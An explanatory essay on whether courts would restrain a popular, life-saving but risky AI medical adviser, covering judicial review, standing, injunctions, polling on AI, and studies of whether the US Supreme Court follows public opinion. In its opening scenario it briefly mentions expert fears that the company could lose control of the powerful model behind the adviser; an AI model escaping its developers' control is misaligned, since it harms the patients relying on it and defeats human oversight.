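# Would courts restrain a popular and beneficial but risky AI technology?

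## What courts can do to a technology

Courts affect technologies in two main ways. They review what governments do with a technology or allow others to do with it, and they hear claims against the companies that make it. It is hard to predict how far judges would use either power against an AI technology that is popular and beneficial but seriously risky.

Suppose most adults in a country consult the same AI medical adviser. It detects dangerous drug combinations and early signs of cancer that busy doctors miss, and it saves about 5,000 lives a year. Some experts think it could also cause a catastrophe, because one faulty update could give tens of millions of people the same wrong advice in a morning. A few of them also fear that the company will lose control of the powerful model behind the adviser, which they think would be worse. Other experts find these scenarios far-fetched, and nobody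 has yet died from either. A group of citizens asks a court to take the adviser out of service, or at least to delay the next version until somebody independent has tested it.

### Judges against majorities

Judicial review is a court's power to decide whether an act of government is lawful, and in many countries to strike down a law that breaks the constitution. Alexander Hamilton gave the best-known defense of it in *The Federalist 78* (1788), while campaigning for New York to ratify the US Constitution. He argued that a legislature has only the authority the people delegated to it, so an act outside that authority is void, just as a deputy's act is void when it exceeds the deputy's instructions. In his view, courts should compare the statute with the constitution because interpreting laws is their job. Judges who refuse to apply an unconstitutional statute, he argued, are enforcing the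 will of the people over that of their agents, not placing themselves above the legislature.

Hamilton thought this power was safe to grant because courts control neither the army nor the budget. They have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and need the executive to carry out their rulings. The same weakness makes the medical adviser a hard case. Hamilton held that a passing majority must obey the constitution until the people formally change it, but conceded that judges would need "an uncommon portion of fortitude" when most of the community supported the violation. That was one reason he wanted federal judges to keep their posts during good behavior, which in practice means for life. He thought judges who depended on voters for their posts would be too inclined to seek popularity.

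Alexander Bickel, a law professor at Yale, took the title of *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962) from Hamilton's essay but rejected its reassurance about judicial review. The people who ratified the constitution are dead, he reasoned, so when unelected judges strike down a statute, they overrule the representatives of a living majority. Bickel called this the countermajoritarian difficulty, and constitutional lawyers have argued about it ever since.

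Five years earlier the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), had doubted that the conflict arises often. A new justice had joined the US Supreme Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to appoint about two in a term. Presidents pick people who share their views, and the Senate must confirm them. Dahl concluded that the Court's policy views are "never for long out of line" with those of what he called the lawmaking majority, the president and the majorities in both houses of Congress.

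Dahl tested this on the 38 cases in which the Court had struck down a federal law within four years of its passage, when the majority behind it was probably still in power. Twenty-three of the cases concerned major policies, and in 17 of those Congress and the president eventually got the policy they wanted. The other 15 concerned minor laws, and in 12 of those Congress did nothing. So the Court's vetoes lasted mostly where nobody in power cared enough to fight them. But some of the fights took decades. Congress outlawed child labor in 1916, and the Court blocked that law in 1918 and a second one in 1922, and did not accept a third until 1941. AI changes every few months, so even a delay of two or three years could have a large effect.

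These numbers have weaknesses. Dahl had little polling data and used the votes of Congress and the president as a stand-in for the national majority, on grounds he called "somewhat uncertain". The count covers only federal statutes, leaving out the Court's many rulings against states. Appointments also come irregularly (no seat changed hands between August 1994 and September 2005), and the mechanism hardly applies in India, where senior judges largely choose new ones. Political scientists have since tested the claim with decades of survey data. The part of the article that holds up best is Dahl's remark, near the end, that the Court is least effective against a current lawmaking majority and most effective when it sets limits for officials, agencies and state governments.

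### Who is before the court

That remark matters here because a lawsuit over the medical adviser would not necessarily put judges in conflict with a national legislature. The lawsuit could take at least five forms.

If a government uses the adviser itself, for example to decide which patients get home care, constitutional rights apply directly, and American judges have been willing to enforce them. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal 2022) describes a woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funds fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a contractor began to use a proprietary algorithm. The court found a breach of due process, the guarantee of fair procedure, because nobody had disclosed which factors the algorithm used or explained the result in her case. In Houston, teachers challenged secret software that scored their performance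 and had led to twelve dismissals. Experts who saw the source code concluded that teachers could not meaningfully verify their scores. The court accepted the due process objection, and the case settled a few months later. Both decisions rested on people's inability to contest the software's output, so the judges did not have to find that the software was dangerous.

Or an agency might have approved the adviser for sale. Judges then ask whether the agency obeyed the statute that governs it, looked at the evidence and gave reasons. A judge who sends the approval back because a safety study is missing can plausibly claim to enforce the legislature's wishes, so the countermajoritarian difficulty is at its mildest. But judges may hold back out of deference, which means choosing to accept the judgment of a legislature, government or agency instead of substituting their own. Deference tends to be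 strong in technical disputes.

If the legislature has expressly permitted the adviser or shielded its makers from liability, as some countries do for nuclear operators, the citizens need a constitutional right to protection from a private danger. US courts rarely recognize such a right. The Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the due process clause does not generally oblige a state to protect people from private violence. The citizens would probably lose in this situation, which is the one Dahl studied.

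A patient harmed by the adviser could instead sue the company for negligence or for a defective product. A state or city might sue for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. In these cases the judge applies ordinary law, which the legislature can change, and doesn't need to strike anything down.

The last possibility is that the legislature bans the adviser and its makers challenge the ban in court, perhaps on the ground that its answers are protected speech. Judicial review could then lift the restraint, and a judge who defers to the legislature would leave it in place. So whether courts would be deferential is not quite the same question as whether they would restrain AI, although people often confuse the two.

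The identity of the defendant matters because constitutional rights mostly bind governments, not companies. In the US Constitution, the First Amendment begins with "Congress", and the Fourteenth forbids any "State" to deny due process or equal protection. The usual reasoning is that a constitution must limit the public power it creates, while legislatures can regulate private conduct by statute. A patient can thus bring a due process claim against a public health service that uses the adviser, but not against a company that sells the same software to private clinics. Some constitutions also bind private persons, as South Africa's bill of rights does where the right in question is suited to it. Katyal worries about the American rule because governments increasingly buy their decisions from contractors, so private companies exercise public power but often escape the duties that would bind an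 official.

### Standing and injunctions

Before a court considers any of this, the citizens have to show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the US Supreme Court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending", though in other cases it has accepted a substantial risk. A disaster that experts think possible, but that has never happened and would affect everyone alike, is hard to fit under either standard. The makers of a banned adviser can show injury easily because they lose sales from the first day. The standing rules therefore favor the party that wants the technology to continue, whatever the judges think of its risks.

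Plaintiffs who get past this stage will usually ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. To get one before trial in a US federal court, they must persuade the judge that they are likely to win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the order serves the public interest. The judge would consider the adviser's benefits under the last two points. If the judge switches it off for the two years before trial, about 10,000 people whom it would have saved may die. If the feared catastrophe would kill five million people, a yearly chance of one in a thousand would mean the same number of expected deaths over those two years. A court has no good way to tell whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, and it would have better evidence of the lives saved than of the risk.

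In 2025 the reach of federal injunctions also shrank. District judges had increasingly issued universal injunctions, which barred the government from enforcing a policy against anyone in the country, not only the people who had sued (*Supreme Court Ends Use of Universal Injunctions*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, 2025). Several judges issued them against President Trump's order limiting birthright citizenship. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress had not given federal courts this power. The Judiciary Act of 1789 let federal courts hear suits "in equity", the branch of English law from which injunctions come. The majority read this as covering only the kinds of remedy that courts of equity granted when the country was founded, and found universal injunctions too unlike any of them. Stanford Law School's *Trump v. CASA and the Future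 of the Universal Injunction* calls this history cherry-picked.

According to the law firm Weil (2025), plaintiffs can still seek a nationwide order in two ways. They can sue as a class under the federal class-certification rules, or they can show that nothing narrower would give the named plaintiffs complete relief. The Court also left alone the remedies in the Administrative Procedure Act, which people use to challenge federal agencies, though the Stanford article treats their survival as a critical open question. Lower courts quickly used the remaining options. According to *Trump v CASA*, an online guide to the ruling, a federal court in New Hampshire certified a nationwide class within two weeks of the ruling, and an appeals court upheld a universal injunction for a group of states before the end of July.

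The ruling would limit courts in some lawsuits over the medical adviser but hardly at all in others. If a president ordered every federal hospital to rely on the adviser, two patients who sued on their own might win protection only for themselves. A suit against the company is different because a court could not remove the danger for the plaintiffs alone. Justice Barrett's majority opinion gives the example of a neighbor who plays loud music. A judge can help the person who sues only by ordering the music turned down, which benefits the whole street. An order to withdraw a faulty model would likewise protect all its users.

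### Five forms of restraint

Court orders that restrain a technology vary widely in severity, and a court that would never consider one kind might readily issue another.

- A ban takes the adviser out of service. It costs the public the whole benefit and leaves the judges exposed if they have misjudged the risk.
- Conditions on use keep it running under limits. A judge might require a doctor to confirm every prescription, or forbid the health service to deny treatment on the adviser's word alone.
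- Delay holds things up while somebody does more work. An agency may have to redo its safety assessment before the next version goes out, or a judge may freeze the launch until trial.
- A court can demand that the legislature decide. US judges do this when they hold that an agency needs clearer authority from Congress for so large a step. Canadian and German judges sometimes declare a law unconstitutional but keep it in force for a period, so that parliament can replace it.
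- Damages make the company pay for harm already done. They leave the product on the market, and the prospect of paying them gives its makers a reason to be careful.

Damages are weak against catastrophe because a company can lose no more than it owns. It has little financial reason to fear a disaster that costs fifty times its assets more than one that just bankrupts it. A court's demand for legislation has a different limit, which is that a determined majority will usually pass the law, as can be seen in Dahl's figures. But the demand answers much of Bickel's objection, since elected politicians get the last word, and it forces them to vote on a risk they may have preferred to ignore.

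### How popular is AI?

All this assumes that most people want the technology. In the United States, polls from 2026 support that assumption only if wanting means using. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, that 24% use them daily, and that one in five uses them for medical advice. But only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one, and 63% thought it was advancing too quickly. The center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported that by June, 52% felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% felt more excited than concerned. Adults under 30, most of whom use chatbots, were no more favorable than older adults.

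How much people dislike AI depends on the question. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 39% said it does more harm, and 9% said it does more good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported no such middle answer to its question about people's day-to-day lives, and 53% said more harm while 34% said more good. People also rate AI more favorably for themselves than for society. In an October poll that ABC News reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% judged AI bad for society, while 50% judged it good for them personally and 49% bad.

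In polls, Americans favor limits on AI but don't want to get rid of it. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked about pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to pause development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) also found that the public would slow development but not stop it. On these figures, most of the public would support a US judge who imposed conditions on AI in general or delayed it for testing.

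That would not remove the conflict with those in power. Dahl treated the lawmaking majority and the national majority as roughly the same, but on AI the two can differ. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey in which 64% of adults held that view and only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Opinion also divides by party. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) found that 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans consider the risks very serious. If appointments shape courts as Dahl described, it will matter which party appointed the judges.

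None of these surveys, though, included a question about a particular AI service with a record of saving lives. Many Americans dislike Congress but keep reelecting their own representative. They might likewise dislike AI in general but value the AI adviser that caught their mother's tumor. A judge who shut down only that product could face far more anger than would be expected from the national figures.

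The assumption of popularity holds up better outside the United States. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) and found that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common overall, often in the same people. Respondents in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks, while those in Europe and North America tended toward nervousness. In a survey that Ipsos (2026) carried out for Google, which has an interest in the result, more than half of respondents in 20 of 21 countries had used an AI application in the past year. The highest court for such a case in one of the enthusiastic countries would be closer to the scenario than the US Supreme Court is now.

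### When a minority bears the cost

A technology that most people like can still harm some people, and one tradition in American law holds that judges should step in when it does. In *Carolene Products* (1938) the Supreme Court said it would generally defer to legislatures on economic regulation. Justice Harlan Stone added a footnote suggesting that courts might look more closely where prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" keeps the ordinary political process from protecting them. John Hart Ely built a theory on this footnote in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He argued that judges should mostly leave policy to elected politicians but intervene when the political process fails, either because officeholders keep voters from removing them or because a majority systematically disregards a minority's interests. On this view judicial review repairs democracy, which partly answers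 Bickel.

Katyal applies the theory to AI. Developers train systems on data that may omit minorities or record past discrimination, and the systems then repeat those patterns in new decisions. The people affected had no part in designing the systems and often cannot find out how they work, so they resemble a group without a voice in the legislature. Katyal concludes that courts should scrutinize AI most closely in these cases, and that someone independent of the system should review what it does. Where lawsuits are too difficult because so little law applies, the essay proposes that independent, quasi-judicial bodies review the systems instead.

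Ely's reasoning fits some of the harm the medical adviser might do. If it misses skin cancer more often in dark-skinned patients while the majority gets excellent care, elections are unlikely to fix the problem, and a judge has a democratic reason to act despite the adviser's popularity. But a catastrophic update that endangers everyone singles out no minority, so Ely's reasoning would leave it to the legislature, on the assumption that voters can protect themselves from a danger they all share. The exception would be the other kind of failure Ely describes, if people in office used an AI system to make themselves impossible to remove.

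Katyal's remedies also work best where the law is already strongest. The West Virginia and Houston plaintiffs had constitutional claims because public bodies had used the software. For private companies, the essay points to the data protection impact assessments that European law requires before high-risk processing of personal data, and treats the "controller" who writes them as a kind of judge. That seems too generous, because the controller is the organization that decides why and how to process the data, often the same company that wants to go ahead. Independent bodies like those Katyal proposes would be a stronger check, but in most countries the legislature would have to pass a law giving them power over private firms.

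## Whether the US Supreme Court follows public opinion

Judges asked to withdraw the medical adviser will know that most of the country wants to keep it. Political scientists have tried for decades to measure whether such knowledge changes the US Supreme Court's decisions. Most have found that the Court's rulings moved left and right with public opinion for at least part of the period since the 1950s, but they disagree about why and about whether this still happens.

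The justices usually deny that they follow public opinion. Sonia Sotomayor told a television interviewer in 2013 that she didn't think she had ever met a judge who responded to it. In *Does the US Supreme Court Respond to Public Opinion?* (2021), Johnson and Strother quote her remark and set out the reasons scholars have given for thinking that the Court does respond.

### Why the Court and the public might agree

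One explanation is Dahl's, that regular appointments keep the Court close to the public without any justice ever looking at a poll.

Justices' views may also change along with the public's, because they live through the same recessions, wars and crime waves and read much of the same news. Political scientists call this "drift" or "attitudinal change". Benjamin Cardozo, who later joined the Court, wrote in 1921 that the "great tides and currents" that sweep up other people do not pass judges by. Rulings that shift for this reason can match public opinion without the justices trying to follow it.

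The remaining explanation is strategic. The Court depends on others to carry out its rulings, and they are more likely to do so if the public respects the Court. Justices who want their rulings carried out might therefore avoid offending the public too much or too often, even when they would prefer a different result.

These explanations lead to different expectations about the medical adviser. If public opinion influences the Court only through appointments, a sudden rise in the adviser's popularity would take many years to affect the Court. If justices' own views drift with the public's, they might come to see the adviser as ordinary because it checks their own prescriptions. The adviser's popularity would itself be an obstacle to restraining it only if justices act strategically, since those who thought it dangerous might leave it running because they feared the reaction.

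### Measuring opinion and rulings

Nearly all the research uses the same two sources. The Supreme Court Database classifies each ruling as liberal or conservative. Policy mood, a yearly index that the political scientist James Stimson built from many survey questions, measures how liberal or conservative the public is.

*Does Public Opinion Influence the Supreme Court?* (Epstein and Martin, 2010) lists the database's rules for classifying rulings, which matter for AI. A ruling is liberal if it favors a criminal defendant, a woman or minority in a civil rights case, or an individual against the government in a dispute over speech, privacy or due process. It is also liberal if it favors the government over a business in a case about economic regulation. The opposite rulings are conservative. Researchers then ask whether liberal rulings become more common as the public mood becomes more liberal.

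Researchers analyzing the same data have reached contradictory conclusions from the start. William Mishler and Reginald Sheehan reported in 1993 that public opinion influenced the Court directly, after a delay. Helmut Norpoth and Jeffrey Segal reexamined that study a year later and found only an indirect influence, through the appointment of justices.

### The evidence for a direct effect

The main difficulty in testing whether the Court follows public opinion is that an event such as a recession could push both the public and the justices to the left without either influencing the other. Casillas, Enns and Wohlfarth designed their study, *How Public Opinion Constrains the U.S. Supreme Court* (2011), to address this problem.

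For each of the 45 terms from 1956 to 2000, they calculated the share of the Court's reversals of lower courts that were liberal. Earlier research had found reversals to be the better guide to the Court's ideological leanings, because the justices mostly take cases to reverse them. They also collected six measures of the social forces that move public opinion: unemployment, inflation, income inequality, the homicide rate, the military share of the federal budget, and the liberal or conservative direction of major new laws. Together these account for 76% of the variation in public mood.

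Casillas and colleagues then estimated how far the same forces had moved the justices. They used the six measures to predict the ideology of the median justice, the one in the middle of the Court, as it appears in the justices' votes. They added this prediction to their main model as a control, along with a score for each justice's ideology at confirmation, based on newspaper editorials. Statisticians call this procedure two-stage least squares and the six measures its instruments. If mood still predicted rulings with these controls, the justices were probably responding to the public, or to something the six measures had missed.

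Mood did still predict rulings. Leaving out the controls, the estimated equation is:

change in liberal share = 1.59 × change in mood + 0.87 × last year's mood − 0.83 × last term's liberal share

Suppose mood moves one point in the liberal direction and stays there. The liberal share of reversals rises by 1.59 points in the same term, slightly overshooting the long-run effect. In the next term, the other two parts of the equation add 0.87 and subtract 0.83 × 1.59, or 1.32, so the total increase falls to 1.14 points. It eventually settles at 0.87 ÷ 0.83, or 1.05 points. This is the long-run multiplier, the full effect once the Court has adjusted.

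Public mood has a modest effect because it varies little, even though each point of mood changes the liberal share by 1.05 percentage points. The standard deviation of mood, a measure of its typical distance from its average, was 4.02 points over these years. A shift of that size changes the liberal share by 4.02 × 1.05, or about 4.2 percentage points, which is fewer than two cases in a term with forty reversals. A comparable shift in the ideology of the median justice changes nearly five cases.

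The estimate is also imprecise. The multiplier is about twice its standard error, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about two. Casillas and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect in only one direction and are easier to pass. They had a theoretical reason to expect a positive effect, but 45 yearly observations are few for such a complex model.

### Whose votes change

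Micheal Giles, Bethany Blackstone and Richard Vining had reached a different conclusion in *The Supreme Court in American Democracy* (2008). They studied the votes of individual justices who served between 1956 and 1999. By Epstein and Martin's summary, public opinion had only a small effect and may have influenced as few as a fifth of the justices. Giles and the others thought drift was the most likely explanation for the effect, and rejected the idea that justices were following opinion to protect the Court's legitimacy.

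Casillas and colleagues had a good reply to part of this. If only the justice who casts the deciding vote in a five-to-four case responds to the public, a study of votes would find almost no influence, even though opinion decided the case. A small effect on votes could therefore become a larger one on outcomes. This doesn't show that the deciding justice was acting strategically, since a justice in the middle of the Court might just be more open to changing their mind.

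Epstein and Martin tried to improve on both approaches by analyzing individual cases, which let them control for differences between cases, such as whether the lower court had ruled liberally and whether the federal government was a party. They used 5,675 cases argued between 1958 and 2008 and a quarterly version of the mood index.

Epstein and Martin found a clear association between public mood and the Court's decisions. When the justices reviewed a conservative ruling in a civil liberties case, the predicted chance of a liberal decision was 59% with the public at its most conservative and 71% with the public at its most liberal. When they reviewed a liberal ruling, the chance rose from 33% to 46%. Epstein and Martin considered these differences quite large, but they are differences between the extremes of public mood over fifty years. A shift of one standard deviation in mood would change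 the chance by less than three percentage points. The median justice's ideology again had more effect. When the Court reviewed a conservative ruling, the chance of a liberal decision was 55% under the most conservative median justice and 78% under the most liberal.

They also found that the odds of a liberal decision fell by about half when the federal government was a party and argued for the conservative side, a bigger effect than moving public mood across its whole range. The ideology of the president, the House and the Senate had no detectable effect once the model included the Court's own ideology. So the Justice Department's position on the medical adviser could predict the result better than public opinion, although the government may also win because it chooses its cases well.

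Epstein and Martin did not claim to have shown that public opinion influences the Court, and they subtitled their article *Possibly Yes (But We're Not Sure Why)*. They had not tested any mechanism, and their results fit drift as well as they fit strategy.

### Famous cases and obscure ones

A lawsuit to shut down the medical adviser would attract wide public attention, which researchers call salience and usually measure by newspaper coverage. Casillas and colleagues found that public opinion influences the justices less in salient cases than in others, though one might expect the opposite.

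They counted a case as salient if it appeared on the front page of the *New York Times* the day after the decision. The long-run multiplier was 1.14 for non-salient cases. For salient cases it was 0.56, with a standard error of 0.76, so they could not distinguish it from zero.

Their explanation is that justices have limited public goodwill and risk losing it when they rule against public opinion, so they do this mainly in the cases they care about most, which tend to be the famous ones. They maintain goodwill by staying close to public opinion in routine cases, which may attract attention later. For example, *Herring v. United States* (2009), which made it easier for prosecutors to use evidence from an unlawful arrest, only reached the front page two weeks after the ruling.

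Casillas and colleagues also tested whether the Court loses public confidence when it defies public opinion in less salient cases. Using surveys from 1973 to 2000, they compared confidence in the Court with confidence in Congress, to keep a general loss of faith in government from distorting the result. The Court's lead over Congress tended to shrink after its less salient rulings moved away from the public mood, though the last few years of the period did not fit this pattern.

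If this account is right, the justices would feel free to follow their own views in a case as prominent as the adviser's. But the evidence for a difference between famous and obscure cases is weak. The two estimates differ, but the difference could be due to chance, according to the article's own footnote. Defying public opinion also makes a ruling more likely to reach the front page, which would make the Court look less responsive in famous cases even if the justices treated every case alike.

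Studies disagree about how a case's salience affects the Court's response to public opinion. Giles and the others also found less influence in salient cases. Matthew Hall, in *The Semiconstrained Court* (2014), found the opposite, that the Court responds only in salient cases. Todd Collins and Christopher Cooper (2016) found a response in cases with very high or very low salience but none in between. Johnson and Strother, who collected these results, point out that they can't all be true.

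### The Warren Court

Johnson and Strother suspected that the complicated models were part of the problem. Each added control gives the researcher another choice, and some controls can produce a correlation where none exists. They reasoned that if the Court follows the public, the connection should appear in a simple comparison and hold in different periods.

They compared mood with the liberal share of rulings in each term from 1952 to 2018. Over the whole period the familiar pattern appears, with a one-point rise in public liberalism accompanying a one-point rise in the liberal share of rulings. If there were no relationship, a pattern at least this strong would appear about one time in a thousand (p = 0.001), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

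Then they divided the terms by chief justice. Under Earl Warren, who led the Court from 1953 to 1969, it ruled liberally more often when the public was more liberal, though the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.073). Under Warren Burger, the trend line was flat. Under William Rehnquist, there was a weak positive relationship (p = 0.041). Under John Roberts, the relationship was negative (p = 0.034), so the Court ruled conservatively more often when the public was more liberal. For all the terms after Warren combined, there was essentially no relationship (p = 0.67).

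They repeated the analysis with individual cases, measuring salience by how much three newspapers covered each case before the decision, which avoids the problem with front pages. After the Warren Court, they found no relationship at high, medium or low salience. A time-series model similar to the one Casillas and colleagues used gave the same result.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that the Court follows public opinion. Thirteen of the 45 terms that Casillas and colleagues studied were under Chief Justice Earl Warren, and those terms may account for much of what they found. Johnson and Strother raise the possibility that even the Warren Court was just a very liberal Court that happened to sit when the public was also very liberal, and was not following public opinion.

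The study's results for separate chief justices deserve less weight. It covers only about 14 terms under Roberts, and with four periods to test, a positive result for one Court and a negative result for the next could easily be chance. The negative result could also have a political cause. Mood tends to move against national policy, becoming more liberal when government moves right, so a president who appoints conservative justices may also be pushing the public to the left. Failing to find a relationship doesn't prove that there is none, because a small effect would be hard to see. Mood has ranged only from about 53 to 72 since 1952, while the liberal share of rulings has ranged from 35 to 80 percent.

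The broadest attempt to combine this evidence is an earlier paper, *Is the US Supreme Court a Driver of Social Change or Driven by it?* (Harris 2019). Harris reviewed 121 pieces of research for the Sentience Institute, a group that studies social movements on behalf of farmed animals. For an average prominent and politically divisive issue, Harris estimated a 70% probability that public opinion directly influences the Court, a 70% probability that it influences the Court through appointments, and a 42.5% probability that salience strengthens the influence.

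The 70% is the chance that a good study would detect any effect, however small, and Harris describes it as a subjective judgment. The review scored each item from −5 to +5, where zero means no evidence either way and +1 would justify 60% confidence. The 26 items on direct influence total 5.25, an average of 0.2, so a typical item would raise an undecided reader's confidence from 50% to 52%. The 32 items on appointments total 15.75. That difference seems more informative than the two identical percentages. Given Johnson and Strother's results, the estimate for direct influence should probably be lower.

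### Polls on individual cases

The mood index is imprecise because a person can be liberal about health care and conservative about crime, and because the index doesn't measure whether the public liked any particular ruling. Asking people how they would decide the cases before the Court is more direct.

Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2022), in *A Decade-Long Longitudinal Survey ...*, compared the Court with the public in three surveys over ten years. The Court had been quite close to the average American, but from 2020 it moved well to the right. The timing suggests that appointments caused the shift. According to The Journalist's Resource, the median justice changed from John Roberts to the more conservative Brett Kavanaugh late in 2020, after Amy Coney Barrett joined the Court. Dahl expected appointments to keep the Court close to the public, but one vacancy was enough to separate them. Whether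 appointments have the effect he expected depends on when seats become vacant and who holds power then.

Grossmann's *Will Supreme Court Opinions Provoke Public Backlash?* reports that Stephen Jessee also found that the public was slow to notice the Court's move. This counts against the strategic explanation, because justices have less reason to stay close to public opinion if people take years to notice that they have moved away from it.

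The same three researchers run SCOTUSPoll, a yearly survey on the term's major cases. According to their memo *What Do The American People Think About the 2023 Supreme Court Cases?*, the polling company YouGov interviewed about 2,000 adults online in April, before most of the rulings. In 2025 the public supported the Court's position in ten significant cases, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. For instance, 80% thought states should be able to make pornographic websites verify their users' ages.

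FiftyPlusOne's *Major Supreme Court decisions this term are underwater with Americans* (2026) reports worse results for the Court in 2026. A majority agreed with the Court in only six of 14 cases, and average agreement was 48%. But the Marquette Law School Poll (2026), taken in late July, found majorities in favor of 11 of 13 rulings from the same term.

The two polls covered different lists of cases, and SCOTUSPoll asked its questions months earlier. Wording and answer options also matter a great deal when people know little about a case. In the Marquette poll, 49% favored the ruling that lets presidents remove the heads of independent agencies and 51% opposed it, with nobody undecided. When YouGov (2026) asked whether presidents should have that power, only 30% agreed with the Court, 51% disagreed, and the remaining fifth took neither side. In the Marquette poll, 37% of adults had heard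 nothing about the decision. How often the Court appears to agree with the public therefore depends heavily on how pollsters treat people who have no opinion yet.

Polls taken after a ruling have another problem, because the ruling may have changed people's minds. Harris thought it somewhat more likely than not that decisions pull opinion toward them, usually by a small amount. Opinion sometimes moves the other way. After the Court struck down laws against gay sex in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), support for legal gay sex fell by around 10% in Gallup's polls. So the Court and the public can agree because the public followed the Court, but a ruling against a popular AI product could also make people more attached to it.

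### The Court's standing in 2026

If justices do protect the Court's reputation, they had plenty of reason to do so in 2026. In July, polls that looked similar gave noticeably different results:

| Poll and question | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: approve of how the Court is doing its job | 33% | 58% | 12% |
| Pew Research Center: favorable opinion of the Court | 45% | 69% | 25% |
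| Marquette: approve of how the Court is doing its job | 47% | 74% | 22% |

Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026) reports the lowest approval of the Court since Gallup began asking in 2000, when 62% approved. Pew Research Center's *Favorable views of the Supreme Court remain near historic low* (2026) reports that 45% viewed the Court favorably, one percentage point above the 2023 low.

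Part of the gap between Gallup and Pew probably comes from the question. People can dislike what the Court has done lately while still thinking well of it as an institution. Republicans seem to have made this distinction after the Court ruled against President Trump on tariffs and birthright citizenship. Their approval in Gallup's polls fell from 79% to 58% in less than a year, while the share with a favorable opinion in Pew's fell only from 71% to 69%. (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party with that party.)

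But Marquette's question is almost the same as Gallup's, and its result is 14 points higher. Marquette's figures include no undecided respondents, while Gallup (2026) recorded 5% without an opinion. Even if all of those people had approved, the gap would still be nine points. Differences in how the pollsters find and reach respondents may account for the rest. Gallup's next reading, by September, was no better for the Court, with 34% approving and 61% disapproving, and trust in the judicial branch had reached a new low, according to *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS* (Lotz, 2026).

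None of these questions quite measures diffuse support, meaning lasting loyalty to the Court as an institution rather than approval of particular rulings. Pew's question probably comes closest, but its results also depend on party. Between August 2020 and August 2022, a period in which the Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, favorable opinion of the Court fell from 67% to 28% among Democrats and hardly changed among Republicans. In Gallup's polls, Republicans' approval of the Court dropped to 18% in 2015, after it legalized same-sex marriage nationwide.

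Low approval can also exist alongside majority support for most rulings. Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette poll, told The Spokesman-Review that people don't follow the Court closely and notice only the big decisions. In June 2026, Verasight's *Where Americans land on the Supreme Court's power* found that 55% thought the Court should decide what the Constitution means even when a majority disagrees, while 54% wanted stronger means of controlling what the Court does.

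Some evidence suggests that losing public support makes the justices more cautious. According to Epstein and Martin's summary, a 2009 study by Tom Clark found that the Court strikes down fewer federal laws when its public support declines. A Court with 33% approval might therefore hesitate to overturn an act of Congress that protected the medical adviser. It has been less cautious with the president. Its tariff and birthright rulings blocked two of Trump's main policies, and in the Marquette poll 66% of the public favored the tariff ruling and 63% favored the birthright ruling.

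### Applying the results to an AI case

The studies can't be used to predict a ruling from the adviser's popularity, because they measure public mood on a left-right scale and support for a technology may not follow that scale. A Republican and a Democrat who have heart disease may both want to keep an adviser that watches their medication.

AI could still become a left-right issue. Stimson found that opinions on subjects as different as crime, welfare, military spending and the environment move together. Democrats are already much more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. If that divide hardens, mood would become a better guide to what people think about AI regulation, though still a poor guide to what they think of one product they use every day.

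The way rulings are classified causes another problem. Suppose Congress bans the adviser and its maker sues. If the Court treats the case as economic regulation and upholds the ban, the database would count the ruling as liberal because the government beat a business. If the Court treats it as a free speech case and strikes down the ban, the ruling would probably also count as liberal, because it favors a speaker over the government. So even if liberal rulings followed liberal mood perfectly, nobody could tell from mood alone whether the Court would uphold the ban.

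The better-supported explanation, appointments, is not much easier to apply. Presidents and senators choose justices for their views on matters such as abortion, guns and the powers of government, and AI has not been comparably important in those choices. Elections therefore don't reliably bring public opinion about AI onto the Court. Justices do bring their general outlook to cases about AI. One whom a president picked for distrusting federal agencies will probably distrust an agency that orders the adviser off the market, whatever voters think of the adviser.

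Polls on particular rulings are more useful, and some concern technology. In the 2026 Marquette poll, 81% favored the decision limiting police access to cell phone location data, making it the most popular of the 13 decisions. A year earlier, SSRS (2025), the company that interviewed people for Marquette, reported that 75% favored the decision upholding a Texas law that requires proof of age on sexually explicit websites. Most people will accept legal limits around a technology they use, though neither ruling took the phone or the internet away from them.

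The public would notice a ruling that switched off the adviser, because tens of millions of patients would learn of its withdrawal the next time they opened it. Most rulings get less attention. In July 2026 only 40% of adults had heard a lot about the birthright citizenship decision, the most widely noticed of the four rulings that Marquette asked about. Few, if any, of the cases in these studies took a service away from so many people at once, so the lack of a correlation since 1969 is weak evidence that the justices would ignore the public in such a case.

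## Why courts need public support to be obeyed

Judges who ordered the medical adviser out of service would need the company to comply or officials to force it to, and a health ministry that relied on the adviser might look for a way to keep it. Political scientists call it evasion when a government or company fails to carry out a ruling, whether openly or through delay, reinterpretation or new legislation. Judges who expect evasion may decide not to rule against the adviser.

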